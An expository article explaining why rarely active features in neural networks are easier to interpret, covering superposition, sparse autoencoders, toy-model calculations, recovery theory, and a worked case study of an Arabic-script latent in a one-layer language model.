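# Why rarely active features in neural networks are easier to interpret, and where simple examples mislead

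## What sparse features are and why researchers look for them

A neural network turns an input, such as a text or an image, into an output through a series of layers. Each layer computes a long list of numbers from the list before it, and interpretability researchers try to work out what those numbers stand for. Some of the units they find inside networks are easy to name. For example, one unit extracted from a small language model responds almost only to text in Arabic script. Other units respond to half of the words in a model's input, and people who look through examples of those words often cannot tell what they have in common.

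Rarely active features are easier to interpret partly because fewer examples are needed to make coincidence unlikely. To name a unit, a researcher collects passages that activate it and looks for something they share. Suppose the shared property holds for one word in a thousand. Two random words would both have it about once in a million tries, so two examples that share it are unlikely to be a coincidence. If the property holds for half of all words, it takes twenty examples to make coincidence equally unlikely, and by then many other descriptions (short words, lower-case words, words in the middle of a sentence) may fit most of the examples too. This calculation assumes that the examples are independent, but neighbouring words are not. It also assumes that the unit responds to one thing, and many units respond to several.

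### Features, neurons and superposition

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. For every token, each layer computes a list of numbers called activations. Together, a layer's activations for a token form a vector, a point in a space with one dimension per activation. In many layers, each activation is the output of one neuron.

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as a text being in French. Researchers usually treat a feature as a direction in the space of activations, meaning a fixed pattern of proportions across the neurons. The more strongly a feature is present, the further the activation vector extends in that direction, and when several features are present, the vector is the sum of their contributions. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) used this picture in *Toy Models of Superposition* but found "feature"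 hard to define. Counting any function of the input would be too broad, while counting only properties that people understand would exclude any others the network has learned. They tentatively defined features as properties that a sufficiently large network would reliably represent with a dedicated neuron, and acknowledged that this definition is slightly circular.

Neural networks would be easiest to interpret if every neuron stood for one feature. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, studied the image classifier InceptionV1 and found many neurons that do, such as detectors for curves at a particular angle. They also found a neuron that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. When they generated images to excite it as much as possible, the images showed whiskers and eyes, furry legs and shiny car fronts, with no subtle shape common to them all. A neuron that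 responds to several unrelated properties is called polysemantic. Such neurons also make connections harder to interpret, because if a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five meanings, the connection between them stands for 25 possible relations. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, report a polysemantic neuron in a language model that responds to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

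The usual explanation is superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has dimensions. A space of *n* dimensions has room for only *n* directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions that are *almost* at right angles can grow exponentially with *n*. A network can therefore store many extra features if it lets their directions overlap a little. This causes interference, because when one feature is active, every feature with an overlapping direction appears slightly active too. If features are rare, few are active at once, so the errors seldom accumulate and the features can still be recovered.

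Polysemantic neurons alone do not prove superposition. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that feature directions can be at right angles to each other and still run diagonally to the neurons. Every neuron then mixes several features, even though the layer has enough dimensions for all of them. With or without superposition, researchers have to look for these directions rather than examine individual neurons.

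### From sparse coding to the sparse autoencoder

The method for finding directions comes from research on vision. Graham, in *What Sparseness Means for Brains, AI, and Learning*, credits Horace Barlow with introducing sparseness in 1972 and David Field with linking it, from 1987 on, to the statistics of natural scenes. In 1996 Olshausen and Field, in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, conjectured that a few descriptors from a large set can represent any given natural image. They cut patches of 16 by 16 pixels from ten photographs of landscapes and had an algorithm learn 192 patterns from which to rebuild the patches. The algorithm jointly minimised the error in the rebuilt patches and a penalty for spreading activity over many patterns. Although they had not programmed it to look for such patterns, most of those it learned were small, localised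 and oriented, much like the patterns of light that excite cells in the primary visual cortex.

The method assumes that most of the things that could be present in a scene or a sentence are absent most of the time. Foldiak and Endres (2008), in *Sparse coding*, argue that an image of millions of pixels has relatively few causes, such as the objects in view and their positions, out of many possible ones. Elhage and colleagues make the same point about language, noting that most tokens do not refer to Martin Luther King. For language models, this remains a hypothesis. Bricken and colleagues relied on it, but wrote that they had only a limited understanding of which features exist in such models, though the known examples looked highly sparse.

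An autoencoder is a network trained to reproduce its input. Classically, its middle layer is smaller than the input, which forces the network to compress. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can have a middle layer much larger than its input, but only a few of that layer's units may be active at a time. The rationale, according to *Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026), is that a whole dataset may span many concepts while a single sentence or image often contains very few.

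The input to the SAE is an activation vector *x* from the network under study. An encoder converts it into a longer vector *f*, and a decoder converts *f* back into an approximation of *x*:

$$f = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Each entry of *f* is the value of one unit of the SAE, called a latent. The encoder matrix $W_{\text{enc}}$ has one row of weights per latent, and the better *x* matches that row, the larger the result. The bias $b_{\text{enc}}$ raises or lowers each result, and the function σ then sets negative results to zero (in some versions, small positive ones too). A latent fires when its final value is above zero. The decoder matrix $W_{\text{dec}}$ has one column per latent, which is that latent's direction in the space of activations. The full set of directions is called the dictionary. The decoder multiplies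 each direction by its latent's value, then adds the products and a constant vector $b_{\text{dec}}$ to get the reconstruction $\hat{x}$.

Training adjusts all these weights to make the following quantity small on average:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

The left-hand term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the original vector and its approximation. The right-hand term is the sparsity penalty, the sum of all latent values multiplied by a number λ that the researcher chooses. Because no latent value is negative, this sum equals the L1 norm. A larger λ pushes more latents to zero but makes the reconstruction worse.

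Suppose *x* is the vector (2, 1) and the dictionary contains three directions of length one: along the first axis, along the second axis, and along *x* itself. The SAE can rebuild *x* exactly with the two axis latents at values 2 and 1, for a penalty of 3λ, or with the third latent alone at √5, for a penalty of about 2.24λ. The penalty therefore favours the single latent. If vectors like *x* are common, this pushes the SAE towards giving them their own latent, whether or not the network under study treats the combination as one thing, because the formula has no term for meaning. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) stress in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, that the objective rewards reconstruction and sparsity, which doesn't guarantee that it recovers a particular structure.

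A common variant drops the penalty and keeps only the *K* largest latents for each input, setting the rest to zero. The dictionaries are large with either method. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on 8 billion activation vectors from a layer of 512 neurons, and focused mostly on one with 4,096 latents.

### Two meanings of "sparse"

"Sparse" can describe either a latent or the encoding of an input. A latent is sparse if it fires on few tokens, and its firing frequency is the share of tokens on which it fires. An input is sparsely encoded if it activates few latents, and the average number of latents active per token is the SAE's L0. Neuroscientists call the first property lifetime sparseness and the second population sparseness.

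An SAE with four latents, run on ten tokens, shows how they are related:

| Latent | Tokens on which it fires | Firing frequency |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 4, 5, 7, 9 | 0.6 |
| B | 2, 5, 8 | 0.3 |
| C | 3, 5 | 0.2 |
| D | 5 | 0.1 |

The firing frequencies add up to 1.2. The number of active latents on each token is 1, 2, 1, 1, 4, 0, 1, 1, 1 and 0, or twelve firings on ten tokens, for an L0 of 1.2. The two figures must agree because both divide the same twelve firings by the same ten tokens. Foldiak and Endres state more generally that, for units that are either on or off, average sparseness is the same whether one averages over units or over inputs. This holds even if the latents are not independent.

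The equality doesn't determine how the total is divided among latents. An L0 of 50 can come from 50,000 latents that each fire on one token in a thousand, or from 100 latents that each fire on half of all tokens. A rule that keeps the *K* largest latents limits how many fire on each token, but it doesn't directly control how often any particular latent fires. An SAE with a low L0 can therefore contain latents that fire constantly. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs (2025)* calls a latent dense if it fires on more than a tenth of tokens. In the example, A, B and C would count as dense, and A alone accounts for half of the L0.

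### How a latent gets a score

Nobody can read through examples for tens of thousands of latents, so researchers have language models do it. *SAEBench* (2025), a standard set of tests for SAEs, first collects passages on which a latent fires. Some are those with the highest activations, and others are a random sample weighted towards high activations. A language model receives these passages with the activating tokens marked and writes a short description of what the latent responds to. A language model judge is then given the description and 14 new, unmarked passages: two with top activations, two from the weighted sample and ten chosen at random. It predicts which of them activate the latent, and the automated interpretability score is the share of the 14 that it gets right.

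That share should be compared with a baseline. If a latent is so rare that none of the ten random passages activates it, a judge who always answers "none" scores 10 out of 14, or 71 percent, without using the description. Random passages are more likely to activate a dense latent. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025), which follows the same procedure, uses windows of 21 tokens. If a latent fires on a tenth of tokens, independently from one token to the next, about 89 percent of such windows contain at least one firing, compared with about 2 percent if it fires on one token in a thousand. If a single firing makes a window count as active, the judge has to find a few active windows among many silent ones for a rare latent, but a few silent windows among many active ones for a dense latent.

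Other scoring methods test the description more strictly. In simulation, a language model uses the description to predict how strongly the latent fires on each token, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and true activations. In fuzzing, the model judges whether a highlighted token activates the latent. Bricken and colleagues had their model Claude predict activations for 540 tokens per latent. They drew half of the examples from across the whole range of activation strengths, because many polysemantic neurons appear to have a single meaning in their strongest examples alone. All these scores depend on the abilities of the describer and the judge as well as on the latent. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations (2025)* calls the measurement indirect for that reason, and *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) attributes most of the variance in such scores to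 choices in the scoring pipeline.

Even a perfect score would show only that a description fits when the latent fires. It would not show that the latent matches a feature of the network. Shi and colleagues note that the network may not use a feature to produce its output, even if words describe that feature well. To show that the network uses it, researchers have to intervene, for example by setting the latent to zero and measuring how the output changes.

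### The dictionary analogy

In May 2024, Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, announced that it had extracted millions of features from one of its commercial models. It explained that neurons combine into features, and features into the model's internal states, much as letters combine into words and words into sentences. In this analogy, a network's state at any moment is a short list of dictionary entries, and a reader who knows the entries can read the state. The analogy is helpful, but it depends on four assumptions, each of which can fail independently.

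The analogy treats features as separate items, each either present or absent. A latent also has a strength when it is on, but the analogy has one entry per concept, and a property that varies along several dimensions at once has no obvious single entry. Lamsiyah and colleagues review work that, for this reason, replaces individual directions with subspaces and curved surfaces.

The analogy also assumes that each entry has the same meaning in every context, although real dictionaries list several senses for most common words. Elhage and colleagues call the corresponding property of networks decomposability, meaning that activations break down into features whose meaning does not depend on the values of other features. They consider it the most important property because without it nobody could study a network piece by piece.

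The assumption that features occur independently of one another is easier to overlook because it enters through the mathematics. Olshausen and Field observe that their sparsity penalty can be interpreted as a probability distribution in which the coefficients are statistically independent. In their basic experiments, Elhage and colleagues switch each artificial feature on or off independently of the others. In real text, however, properties tend to occur together. For example, a passage in Arabic script is more likely than other passages to mention Cairo.

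Finally, a dictionary is useful for reading a model only if it is close to complete. Anthropic said in the same announcement that its millions of features were a small subset of the concepts the model had learned, and that finding every concept with its current techniques would take far more computation than training the model. In the much smaller model that Bricken and colleagues studied, the dictionary of 4,096 latents preserved 79 percent of the layer's contribution to predicting the next token, and one with 131,072 latents preserved 94.5 percent. They expected each further gain to require more features than the one before.

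## Two features in one dimension, and why rarity lets them be told apart

The smallest case of superposition is a one-dimensional layer that stores two features. Shi and colleagues solve this case exactly, and their solution shows how the error in reading a feature depends on how often features are active.

### Reading two features from one number

Two features, $f_1$ and $f_2$, are each on (1) with probability *p* and otherwise off (0), independently of each other. The layer stores only their difference, $h = f_1 - f_2$, so $f_1$ raises $h$ and $f_2$ lowers it. Two exactly opposite directions are called an antipodal pair.

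We estimate each feature from *h* with a formula called a readout. The readout here uses the ReLU function, which sets negative numbers to zero. It estimates $f_1$ as ReLU(*h*) and $f_2$ as ReLU(−*h*).

| $f_1$ | $f_2$ | Probability | *h* | Estimate of $f_1$ | Estimate of $f_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | (1 − *p*)² | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | *p*(1 − *p*) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | *p*(1 − *p*) | −1 | 0 | 1 |
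| 1 | 1 | *p*² | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The readout fails only when both features are on. They cancel and leave *h* at zero, the same value as when neither is on, so no readout could tell the two cases apart. This confusion matters less as the features become rarer. At *p* = 0.5, half of the inputs with *h* = 0 contain both features, but at *p* = 0.01 only about one in 9,800 does.

A common way to grade a readout is to divide its average squared error by the variance of the feature, which is the error of always guessing the feature's average. The result is the unexplained share of variance. For either feature, the squared error is 1 with probability *p*² and otherwise 0, and the variance is *p*(1 − *p*), so the unexplained share is

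$$\frac{p^2}{p(1-p)} = \frac{p}{1-p}.$$

At *p* = 0.5 this is 100 percent, which is no better than guessing the average. It falls to 11 percent at *p* = 0.1 and to 1 percent at *p* = 0.01.

The ReLU is essential to this result. A linear readout can only multiply *h* by a fixed number and add a constant, and its best estimate of $f_1$ is *p* + *h*/2. With *p* = 0.01, this estimate is 0.51 when only $f_1$ is on and −0.49 when only $f_2$ is on. The error is about a half whenever a single feature is active, so making coincidences rarer doesn't help. The linear readout explains exactly half of the variance at every *p*. Researchers often test whether a network represents a feature by training a linear readout, or probe, to detect it. As Shi and colleagues point out, a low score doesn't necessarily mean that the feature is absent.

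The layer could instead keep $f_1$ and drop $f_2$. It would reproduce $f_1$ perfectly, and guessing the average for $f_2$ would give an error of *p*(1 − *p*). The antipodal pair has a total error of 2*p*², which is smaller whenever *p* is below one third and about fifty times smaller at *p* = 0.01.

If the two features have different probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$, the same calculation gives an unexplained share of $p_2/(1-p_1)$ for $f_1$. Suppose $f_1$ is on half the time and $f_2$ one time in a hundred. Then 2 percent of the common feature's variance is unexplained, compared with just over 50 percent of the rare one's. A feature is therefore easy to read when the features that overlap with it are rare, and its own rarity mostly makes those other features easier to read. This supports the idea that a network full of rare features can store them compactly, but it doesn't show that a rare feature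 is easier to read than a common one in the same layer.

### What trained toy models do

In the antipodal example, the arrangement was chosen by hand. Elhage and colleagues tested in 2022 whether training would produce such arrangements. Each input to their toy model is a list *x* of artificial features. A feature is zero with probability *S*, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The model compresses the list into fewer dimensions and then tries to rebuild it:

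$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \text{ReLU}(W^{\top}h + b)$$

Each column of the matrix *W* is the direction of one feature. Multiplying by the transpose of *W* and adding the bias *b* gives an estimate of each feature's value. Training minimises the squared error in these estimates, with more weight on features the researchers mark as important. Because the researchers made the features, they could look at *W* and see which ones the model had stored and in which directions.

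The best-known experiment in "Toy Models of Superposition" trains a model to represent five features in two dimensions. When all the features are always active, the model stores the two most important ones at right angles and drops the other three. Principal component analysis (PCA), a classical method that keeps the directions in which data vary most, would do much the same. As the features become rarer, the model stores more of them. Here, pairs of features pointing in opposite directions (antipodal pairs) appear at moderate sparsity, and other shapes appear when the features are rarer still. Five equally important features that are each active 5 percent of the time form a regular pentagon.

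In a pentagon, each direction is 72 degrees from its two neighbours and 144 degrees from the other two. If one feature is active at strength 1 and all directions have length one, the false readings are 0.31 for its neighbours and −0.81 for the others. The ReLU removes the negative readings from this interference. The trained models counter the positive ones with a small negative bias, which pushes weak readings below zero, and use slightly longer direction vectors to restore the strength of the true signal. This works well as long as features are seldom active together. If each of the five features is active on 5 percent of inputs, exactly one is active on about 20 percent of inputs, and two or more on about 2 percent.

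A version of the model without the final ReLU never benefits from storing extra features this way, however sparse they are, because readings that are wrongly negative also count as errors. *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders* (Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner, 2026) has since made part of this rigorous by proving upper and lower bounds on the error for a family of activation functions. The bounds are tight when features are very sparse.

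Elhage and colleagues also changed how often one feature in the pentagon was active. When they made it more frequent, the other directions moved away from it. When they made it rarer, the others moved closer, until the pentagon collapsed into two antipodal pairs and the model no longer stored the rarest feature. Training thus gave more room to common features, which cause more interference. Rare features are easier to store because they interfere less, but omitting one also adds little to the model's average error.

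With 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, the researchers measured what fraction of a dimension each feature occupied. They divided the squared length of the feature's direction by the sum of the squared projections of all features, including itself, onto that direction. A feature with a dimension to itself scores 1, one in an antipodal pair scores 1/2, and one in a pentagon scores 2/5. The scores clustered at a few such fractions, and the average stayed close to 1/2 over a wide range of sparsity.

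Training can also fail to separate features. In a comment published with the paper, Tom McGrath of DeepMind exactly solved the case of two features in one dimension, without the bias. When both features are important and frequently active, the best weights can be nearly equal instead of opposite, at about 0.71 each. The layer then stores roughly the sum of the features, even though they are independent. McGrath called this the "confused feature" regime. A researcher examining such a unit would see it respond to two unrelated properties with the same sign.

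### Why sparse features pick out one set of axes

In the toy model, the readout uses the matrix that stored the features. A researcher studying a real network has only its activation vectors and must find both the features' directions and their values. Sparsity helps with this too, but for a different reason.

Suppose we plot the values of two independent features for thousands of inputs as points in a plane. If both features follow the same Gaussian distribution around zero, the points form a round cloud that looks the same from every angle, so we can't tell which pair of perpendicular axes belongs to the features, however much data we have. If the features are rarely active, most points sit at the centre and most of the others lie on one of the features' axes, so the points form a cross whose arms show the features' directions.

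Forré (2026) sets out the general theory in *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis*. Independent component analysis (ICA) assumes that the data are a linear mixture of independent hidden variables. If those variables are Gaussian, rotating them leaves the distribution of the data unchanged. If they are not, and the mixing loses no information, the data determine them up to their order, scale and sign. *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (2023) gives the intuition that each hidden variable is a direction in which the data look least Gaussian. This is because a mixture of independent variables is usually closer to Gaussian than the variables themselves.

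A feature that is on half the time isn't rare, but it is still far from Gaussian, so ICA could in principle find it. Rarity matters more for sparse autoencoders because their training penalises the sum of latent values. A small calculation shows when this penalty favours the right axes.

Let two coefficients, *a* and *b*, each be zero with probability 1 − *p*, and otherwise +1 or −1 with equal chance. On the true axes, the expected sum of their absolute values is 2*p*. Now turn the axes by 45 degrees. The new coefficients are (*a* + *b*)/√2 and (*a* − *b*)/√2. If only one of *a* and *b* is active, both new coefficients have size 1/√2, for a sum of √2. If both are active, one new coefficient has size √2 and the other is zero, so the sum is again √2. The expected sum is therefore √2 times the chance that at least one is active:

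$$\sqrt{2}\,(2p - p^2)$$

This is larger than 2*p* when *p* is below 2 − √2, or about 0.59, and smaller when *p* is above it.

| *p* | Expected sum on the true axes | After a turn of 45 degrees |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.020 | 0.028 |
| 0.1 | 0.200 | 0.269 |
| 0.5 | 1.000 | 1.061 |
| 0.9 | 1.800 | 1.400 |

At *p* = 0.01, the penalty is about 41 percent higher for the wrong axes than for the right ones. At *p* = 0.5, it is only 6 percent higher, and at *p* = 0.9 it is lower for the wrong axes. Most points then lie at the four corners of a square, and the wrong axes run through those corners, so a single coefficient is enough to describe each point. The method would produce one unit for "*a* and *b* have the same sign" and another for "they have opposite signs". Both units would mix the two features, although the data contain enough information to separate them.

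The threshold of 0.59 depends on which values the active coefficients take. If they come from a Gaussian distribution instead of being +1 or −1, the same calculation favours the true axes at every *p* below 1, and at *p* = 1 all rotations tie. Unlike the coefficients in this example, the latents in sparse autoencoders cannot be negative, so a sparse autoencoder would need two latents to cover both directions along an axis.

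Wu and Yu (2015), in *Local Identifiability of $l_1$-minimization Dictionary Learning*, extend this kind of result to many dimensions and to directions that are not at right angles. They assume as many features as dimensions, no noise, and Gaussian values for the active coefficients. They then work out when the true dictionary is a local minimum of the expected sum of absolute coefficients, meaning that any small change to it would increase the sum. If no two directions overlap by more than μ (the cosine of the angle between them), the true dictionary is a local minimum for up to roughly 1/μ² active features per input. In one of their illustrations, two directions overlap by 0.7 and each feature is active a fifth of the time. The true dictionary is still a local minimum there, even though some points fall between the two lines.

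Even if the true dictionary is a local minimum, a search may settle in a different one. Wu and Yu started the search at the true dictionary in their simulations, so they tested whether it would stay there, not whether it could get there from elsewhere.

### How many features can be recovered, and under what conditions

Compressed sensing is the mathematics of recovering a sparse list of numbers from a few measurements. It assumes the directions are known. If at most *k* out of *d* features are active at once, a number of dimensions proportional to *k* log(*d*/*k*) is enough for exact recovery. The directions must satisfy a condition called restricted isometry, which requires roughly that compression preserve the lengths of all sparse vectors, and the readout must solve an optimisation problem for each input. According to Shi and colleagues, a single linear readout that works for every combination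 of active features needs a number of dimensions that grows almost as fast as the square of *k*.

Spreading directions as far apart as possible does not guarantee recovery. For example, three features can have directions 120 degrees apart in a plane. If only one is active, the other two get negative readings, which the ReLU removes, so the readout is exact. If two are active at strength 1, each gets a reading of only one half. If all three are equally active, their directions add up to zero, and no readout can distinguish this from an input with no active features.

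Elhage and colleagues applied a compressed-sensing bound to their toy model. If each feature is active with probability *p*, the number of dimensions must grow in proportion to the number of features times *p* log(1/*p*). With natural logarithms and the unknown constant left out, this allows about 4 features per dimension at *p* = 0.1, 22 at *p* = 0.01 and 145 at *p* = 0.001. They treat the bound as an upper limit on superposition, because the toy model's readout is much simpler than a compressed-sensing algorithm.

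Sparse autoencoders have a similar weakness because their encoder does not solve an optimisation problem for each input. *From superposition to sparse codes* (Klindt, O'Neill et al., 2025) cites a proof that such encoders fall short of the best possible recovery, and reports that more complex encoders improve both recovery and interpretability. Another method may therefore be able to recover a feature that an autoencoder misses.

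The conditions are stricter when the directions are unknown. *Identifiability of overcomplete independent component analysis* (2024) states that when independent, non-Gaussian features outnumber the dimensions, the data determine the features' directions if and only if no two lie on the same line. The antipodal pair fails this condition. Its layer takes only the values −1, 0 and 1, which a single feature with three possible values would explain equally well. The readout in the opening example can recover both features only because the number of features was specified in advance.

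*When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?* (2011) drops the assumption of independence and instead requires that at most *k* features are active in each sample and that two different combinations of *k* features never produce the same vector. Given enough suitably varied samples, any other dictionary that describes the data as sparsely must then be the same one, apart from the order and scale of its features. The theorem guarantees this when the number of samples is *k* times the square of the number of ways to choose *k* features, which is about 49 million for 100 features taken two at a time. Fewer samples may be enough in practice, but the number needed for the guarantee grows quickly with the number of features.

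None of these theorems guarantees that training a sparse autoencoder will find the dictionary. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) examines this for independent features that are all equally rare, and Shi and colleagues summarise its result as recovery only under stringent sparsity conditions. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) proves that a modified training method recovers every feature, even when features outnumber dimensions, if the data follow its statistical model. The proof does not establish that the activations of language models meet this condition.

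Early experiments also gave mixed results. In a comment on the toy-model paper, Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge of the research company Conjecture reported that they had mixed artificial features into a dataset, and that a sparse autoencoder with the usual penalty learned directions almost identical to the true ones. Their attempt on a small language model was inconclusive. Experiments on larger synthetic datasets have since found rare features that autoencoders miss.

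### What the toy model leaves out

The toy model assumes a fixed list of known features, which in most of the experiments are independent and equally sparse. The tidiest shapes also require the features to be equally important. Elhage and colleagues wrote that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks", and thought the geometry was probably partly a quirk of the model. They expected superposition itself, and the mixture of polysemantic and single-meaning neurons, to carry over. When they tried features that occur together, the arrangements changed and the model sometimes merged two features into one.

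Researchers at Redwood Research later repeated the experiments with other activation functions and found a quite different boundary between storing a feature alone and storing it in superposition. Shi and colleagues describe a related model by Scherlis and others in which sharing a dimension can help only if a feature's kurtosis, a measure of how much rare large values dominate its distribution, exceeds 3, the value for a Gaussian. If a coefficient is nonzero with probability *p*, and is then either +1 or −1, its kurtosis is 1/*p*, so sharing can help only when *p* is below 1/3. In this model too, the benefit of sharing depends on how the feature's distribution compares with a Gaussian, and rarity is one way to meet the condition.

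The essay *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* questions the toy model's penalty for every positive false reading, however slight, because real networks presumably learn to ignore very small ones. As evidence, it cites sparse autoencoders that round weak readings down to zero, which outperformed the standard kind. This evidence is indirect, since it concerns the tool and not the network under study. The essay also observes that rarity reduces the pressure to separate features. If two features almost never occur together, mixing them up adds little to the training loss, so other influences, such as random noise in the updates, could lead them to share a neuron even in a layer with room for both.

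Interference also affects the connections between features. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) returned to the toy model with 100 features, each active 2 percent of the time, in 20 dimensions. The matrix $W^{\top}W$ contains the effective connection from every input feature to every output feature. Since the task is only to copy the input, each feature should connect only to itself. The compressed model has many other connections, and the researchers call the unhelpful ones interference weights. When they trained two models from different random starting points, the useful connections were positive in both, but the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other.

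In that simple model, one could discard the small connections and keep the large ones. The researchers then built a version with 128 features, 16 dimensions and a more complicated task, in which useful and useless connections overlapped in size. They ask readers to treat these findings as preliminary and low-confidence. If the problem also occurs in language models, a researcher could know every feature direction exactly and still misjudge which features influence which.

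### Why a recoverable feature may still have no name

These calculations don't depend on what the features mean. Let $f_1$ be active when the current token is on a random list of 1 percent of a model's vocabulary, and define $f_2$ the same way with another random list. If the two are independent and each is active on 1 percent of tokens, the antipodal layer stores them with the same 1 percent of unexplained variance as any other such pair. In a layer with two dimensions, the sparsity penalty would pick out their axes just as reliably, even though nobody could describe either feature without listing its tokens.

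Any argument from sparsity to interpretability therefore needs an additional premise about which features networks learn. Klindt and colleagues explicitly assume that the true features are more interpretable than linear combinations of them. For example, they consider a neuron that responds to elephants easier to interpret than one that responds to both elephants and balls. The assumption is plausible for features like these, but it helps little when a feature is an arbitrary list of tokens, because that feature is as hard to describe as a mixture. Researchers have to examine the features they find to learn whether the rare features of real networks are more like elephants or arbitrary lists.

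## The Arabic-script feature and how a rare feature gets its name

The Arabic-script latent, which researchers extracted from a real language model, is unusually easy to check. Every character has a code number that shows which script it belongs to, so a computer can decide whether a token is Arabic. Bricken and colleagues studied this latent closely, along with others for Hebrew script, DNA sequences and base64 (a way of writing binary data as letters and digits), because these contexts are simple to define. They call these examples cherry-picked and note that a context such as text about fantasy games would be much harder to define.

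### From examples to a label

The language model has a single layer, in which an attention block gathers information from earlier tokens and 512 neurons then process the result. It was trained on 100 billion tokens of text. The latent for Arabic script is number 3,450 of the 4,096 in the main dictionary.

The label comes from reading passages that activate the latent. These were in Arabic, Farsi and Urdu, which share a script, so "Arabic script" fits better than "Arabic". However, a label based on a few passages is only a guess about the other tokens that activate the latent.

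To test the guess, the researchers computed a score for each token that compares how probable the text would be in Arabic script with how probable it is in the training data overall. For most tokens, the character codes show whether the text is in Arabic script. But an Arabic character is often split into two tokens, and neither fragment alone identifies the script. For these fragments, the researchers sampled random occurrences and counted how often each one was part of an Arabic character.

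| Tokens | Share in Arabic script | Relative to all tokens |
|---|---|---|
| All training tokens | 0.13% | 1 |
| Latent fires at any strength | 81% | about 620 times |
| Latent barely fires | 25% | about 190 times |
| Activation above 5 | 98% | about 750 times |

At high activations the label is almost always right, but at the lowest it is wrong three times out of four. Some of these errors come from the test, which counts punctuation as non-Arabic even in the middle of an Arabic sentence. Others may occur because the latent's direction differs slightly from the feature's. Bricken and colleagues worry less about weak activations because, in a one-layer model, a latent's effect on the output is roughly proportional to its activation.

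The latent also fails to fire on some Arabic text. In a random sample of passages, it did not fire on five occurrences of the prefix "al-" (Arabic for "the"), and a different latent fired on exactly those tokens. When a character is split into two tokens, latent 3,450 typically fires only on the last, while another latent fires on the first. Over 40 million tokens, its activation has a correlation of 0.74 with the computed measure of Arabic script. The label therefore describes well where the latent fires, but is less reliable for predicting where it won't.

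### How firing frequency limits what examples can show

The last column of the table gives the enrichment of Arabic script, meaning how much more common it is among the tokens that activate the latent than among all tokens. A latent's firing frequency sets an upper limit on the enrichment of any property. The tokens that have a property and also activate the latent cannot outnumber all the tokens that have the property, so

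$$P(\text{property} \mid \text{fires}) = \frac{P(\text{property and fires})}{P(\text{fires})} \le \frac{P(\text{property})}{P(\text{fires})}$$

and therefore

$$\frac{P(\text{property} \mid \text{fires})}{P(\text{property})} \le \frac{1}{P(\text{fires})}.$$

When a latent fires on half of all tokens, a property can be at most twice as common among those tokens as it is overall. When the latent fires on only one token in a thousand, the property can be up to a thousand times as common. Arabic script is about 620 times more common where latent 3,450 fires, so by the same reasoning that latent can fire on at most about one token in 620, or 0.16 percent.

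When enrichment is high, a few examples can settle a label. Suppose that either 81 percent of a latent's firings are on Arabic script, or its firing has nothing to do with script. Each Arabic example multiplies the odds of the first hypothesis by about 620, so two independent examples multiply them by nearly 390,000. A non-Arabic example only divides the odds by about five. For a latent that fires on half of all tokens, no single example can multiply the odds by more than two, so reaching the same confidence takes at least 19 examples. Adding tokens on which this latent is inactive doesn't raise this limit, because inactivity also has a probability of one half.

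The inequality sets only a ceiling, and rare latents can fall far below it. The dictionary contained 292 latents that fired on fewer than one token in a million, which puts their ceiling above a million. But Bricken and colleagues report that almost no such latents are interpretable, and they suspect that training the autoencoder produces them. In a comment published with the paper, the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda described a similar group in another one-layer model. More than half of the latents there fired on fewer than one token in 10,000, and nearly all of these had the same encoder direction, which Nanda could not interpret.

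The ceiling also explains why a unit's strongest examples can be misleading. The inequality still holds if we count only activations above some threshold, and any unit will rarely exceed a high enough threshold. In randomly chosen passages, the average neuron in this model was active on 46 percent of tokens. Among all the tokens that activate such a neuron, no property can be more than 2.2 times as common as usual, but its top 20 examples could still all be in Korean.

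Fine distinctions are harder to establish than broad ones for a similar reason. Latent 3,450 is rare in text overall, but not within Arabic text. If it fires on half of the Arabic tokens, for example, no property can be more than twice as common among the tokens it fires on as among Arabic tokens generally. Finding the rule about split characters therefore takes more than the handful of passages needed to identify the script.

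Finding the finer label can take a lot of work. Three latents in the dictionary fire on base64 text. One fires more on letters and another on digits, but the researchers saw no obvious rule for the third until they noticed that it responded particularly to a token that decodes to six spaces. This led them to discover that the latent fires on base64 strings that encode ordinary text.

### What the latent does, and why no neuron would do instead

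To check that the network uses the latent, Bricken and colleagues traced its direction through the weights that lead to the output. The latent has little effect on most tokens, but it raises the probability of a separate group of Arabic characters and fragments of them. Setting the latent to zero throughout a passage made the model worse at predicting the Arabic tokens. The only predictions that improved were for punctuation that other scripts also use. The researchers also gave the model the numbers from 1 to 10 and held the latent at its highest observed value. The model produced text in Arabic script instead of continuing the count.

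They then checked whether the autoencoder had just recovered an existing neuron. Among the top 20 examples for each of the 512 neurons, Arabic script appeared only once. The latent's direction has substantial weights on 27 neurons, and the three largest weights are negative. The neuron whose activation correlates best with the latent responds to a mixture of non-English languages, with Arabic as a small part. Sharing a neuron among languages makes sense in a network with few neurons, because a passage is rarely in more than one language. Someone who examined the neurons one at a time would have missed the Arabic feature.

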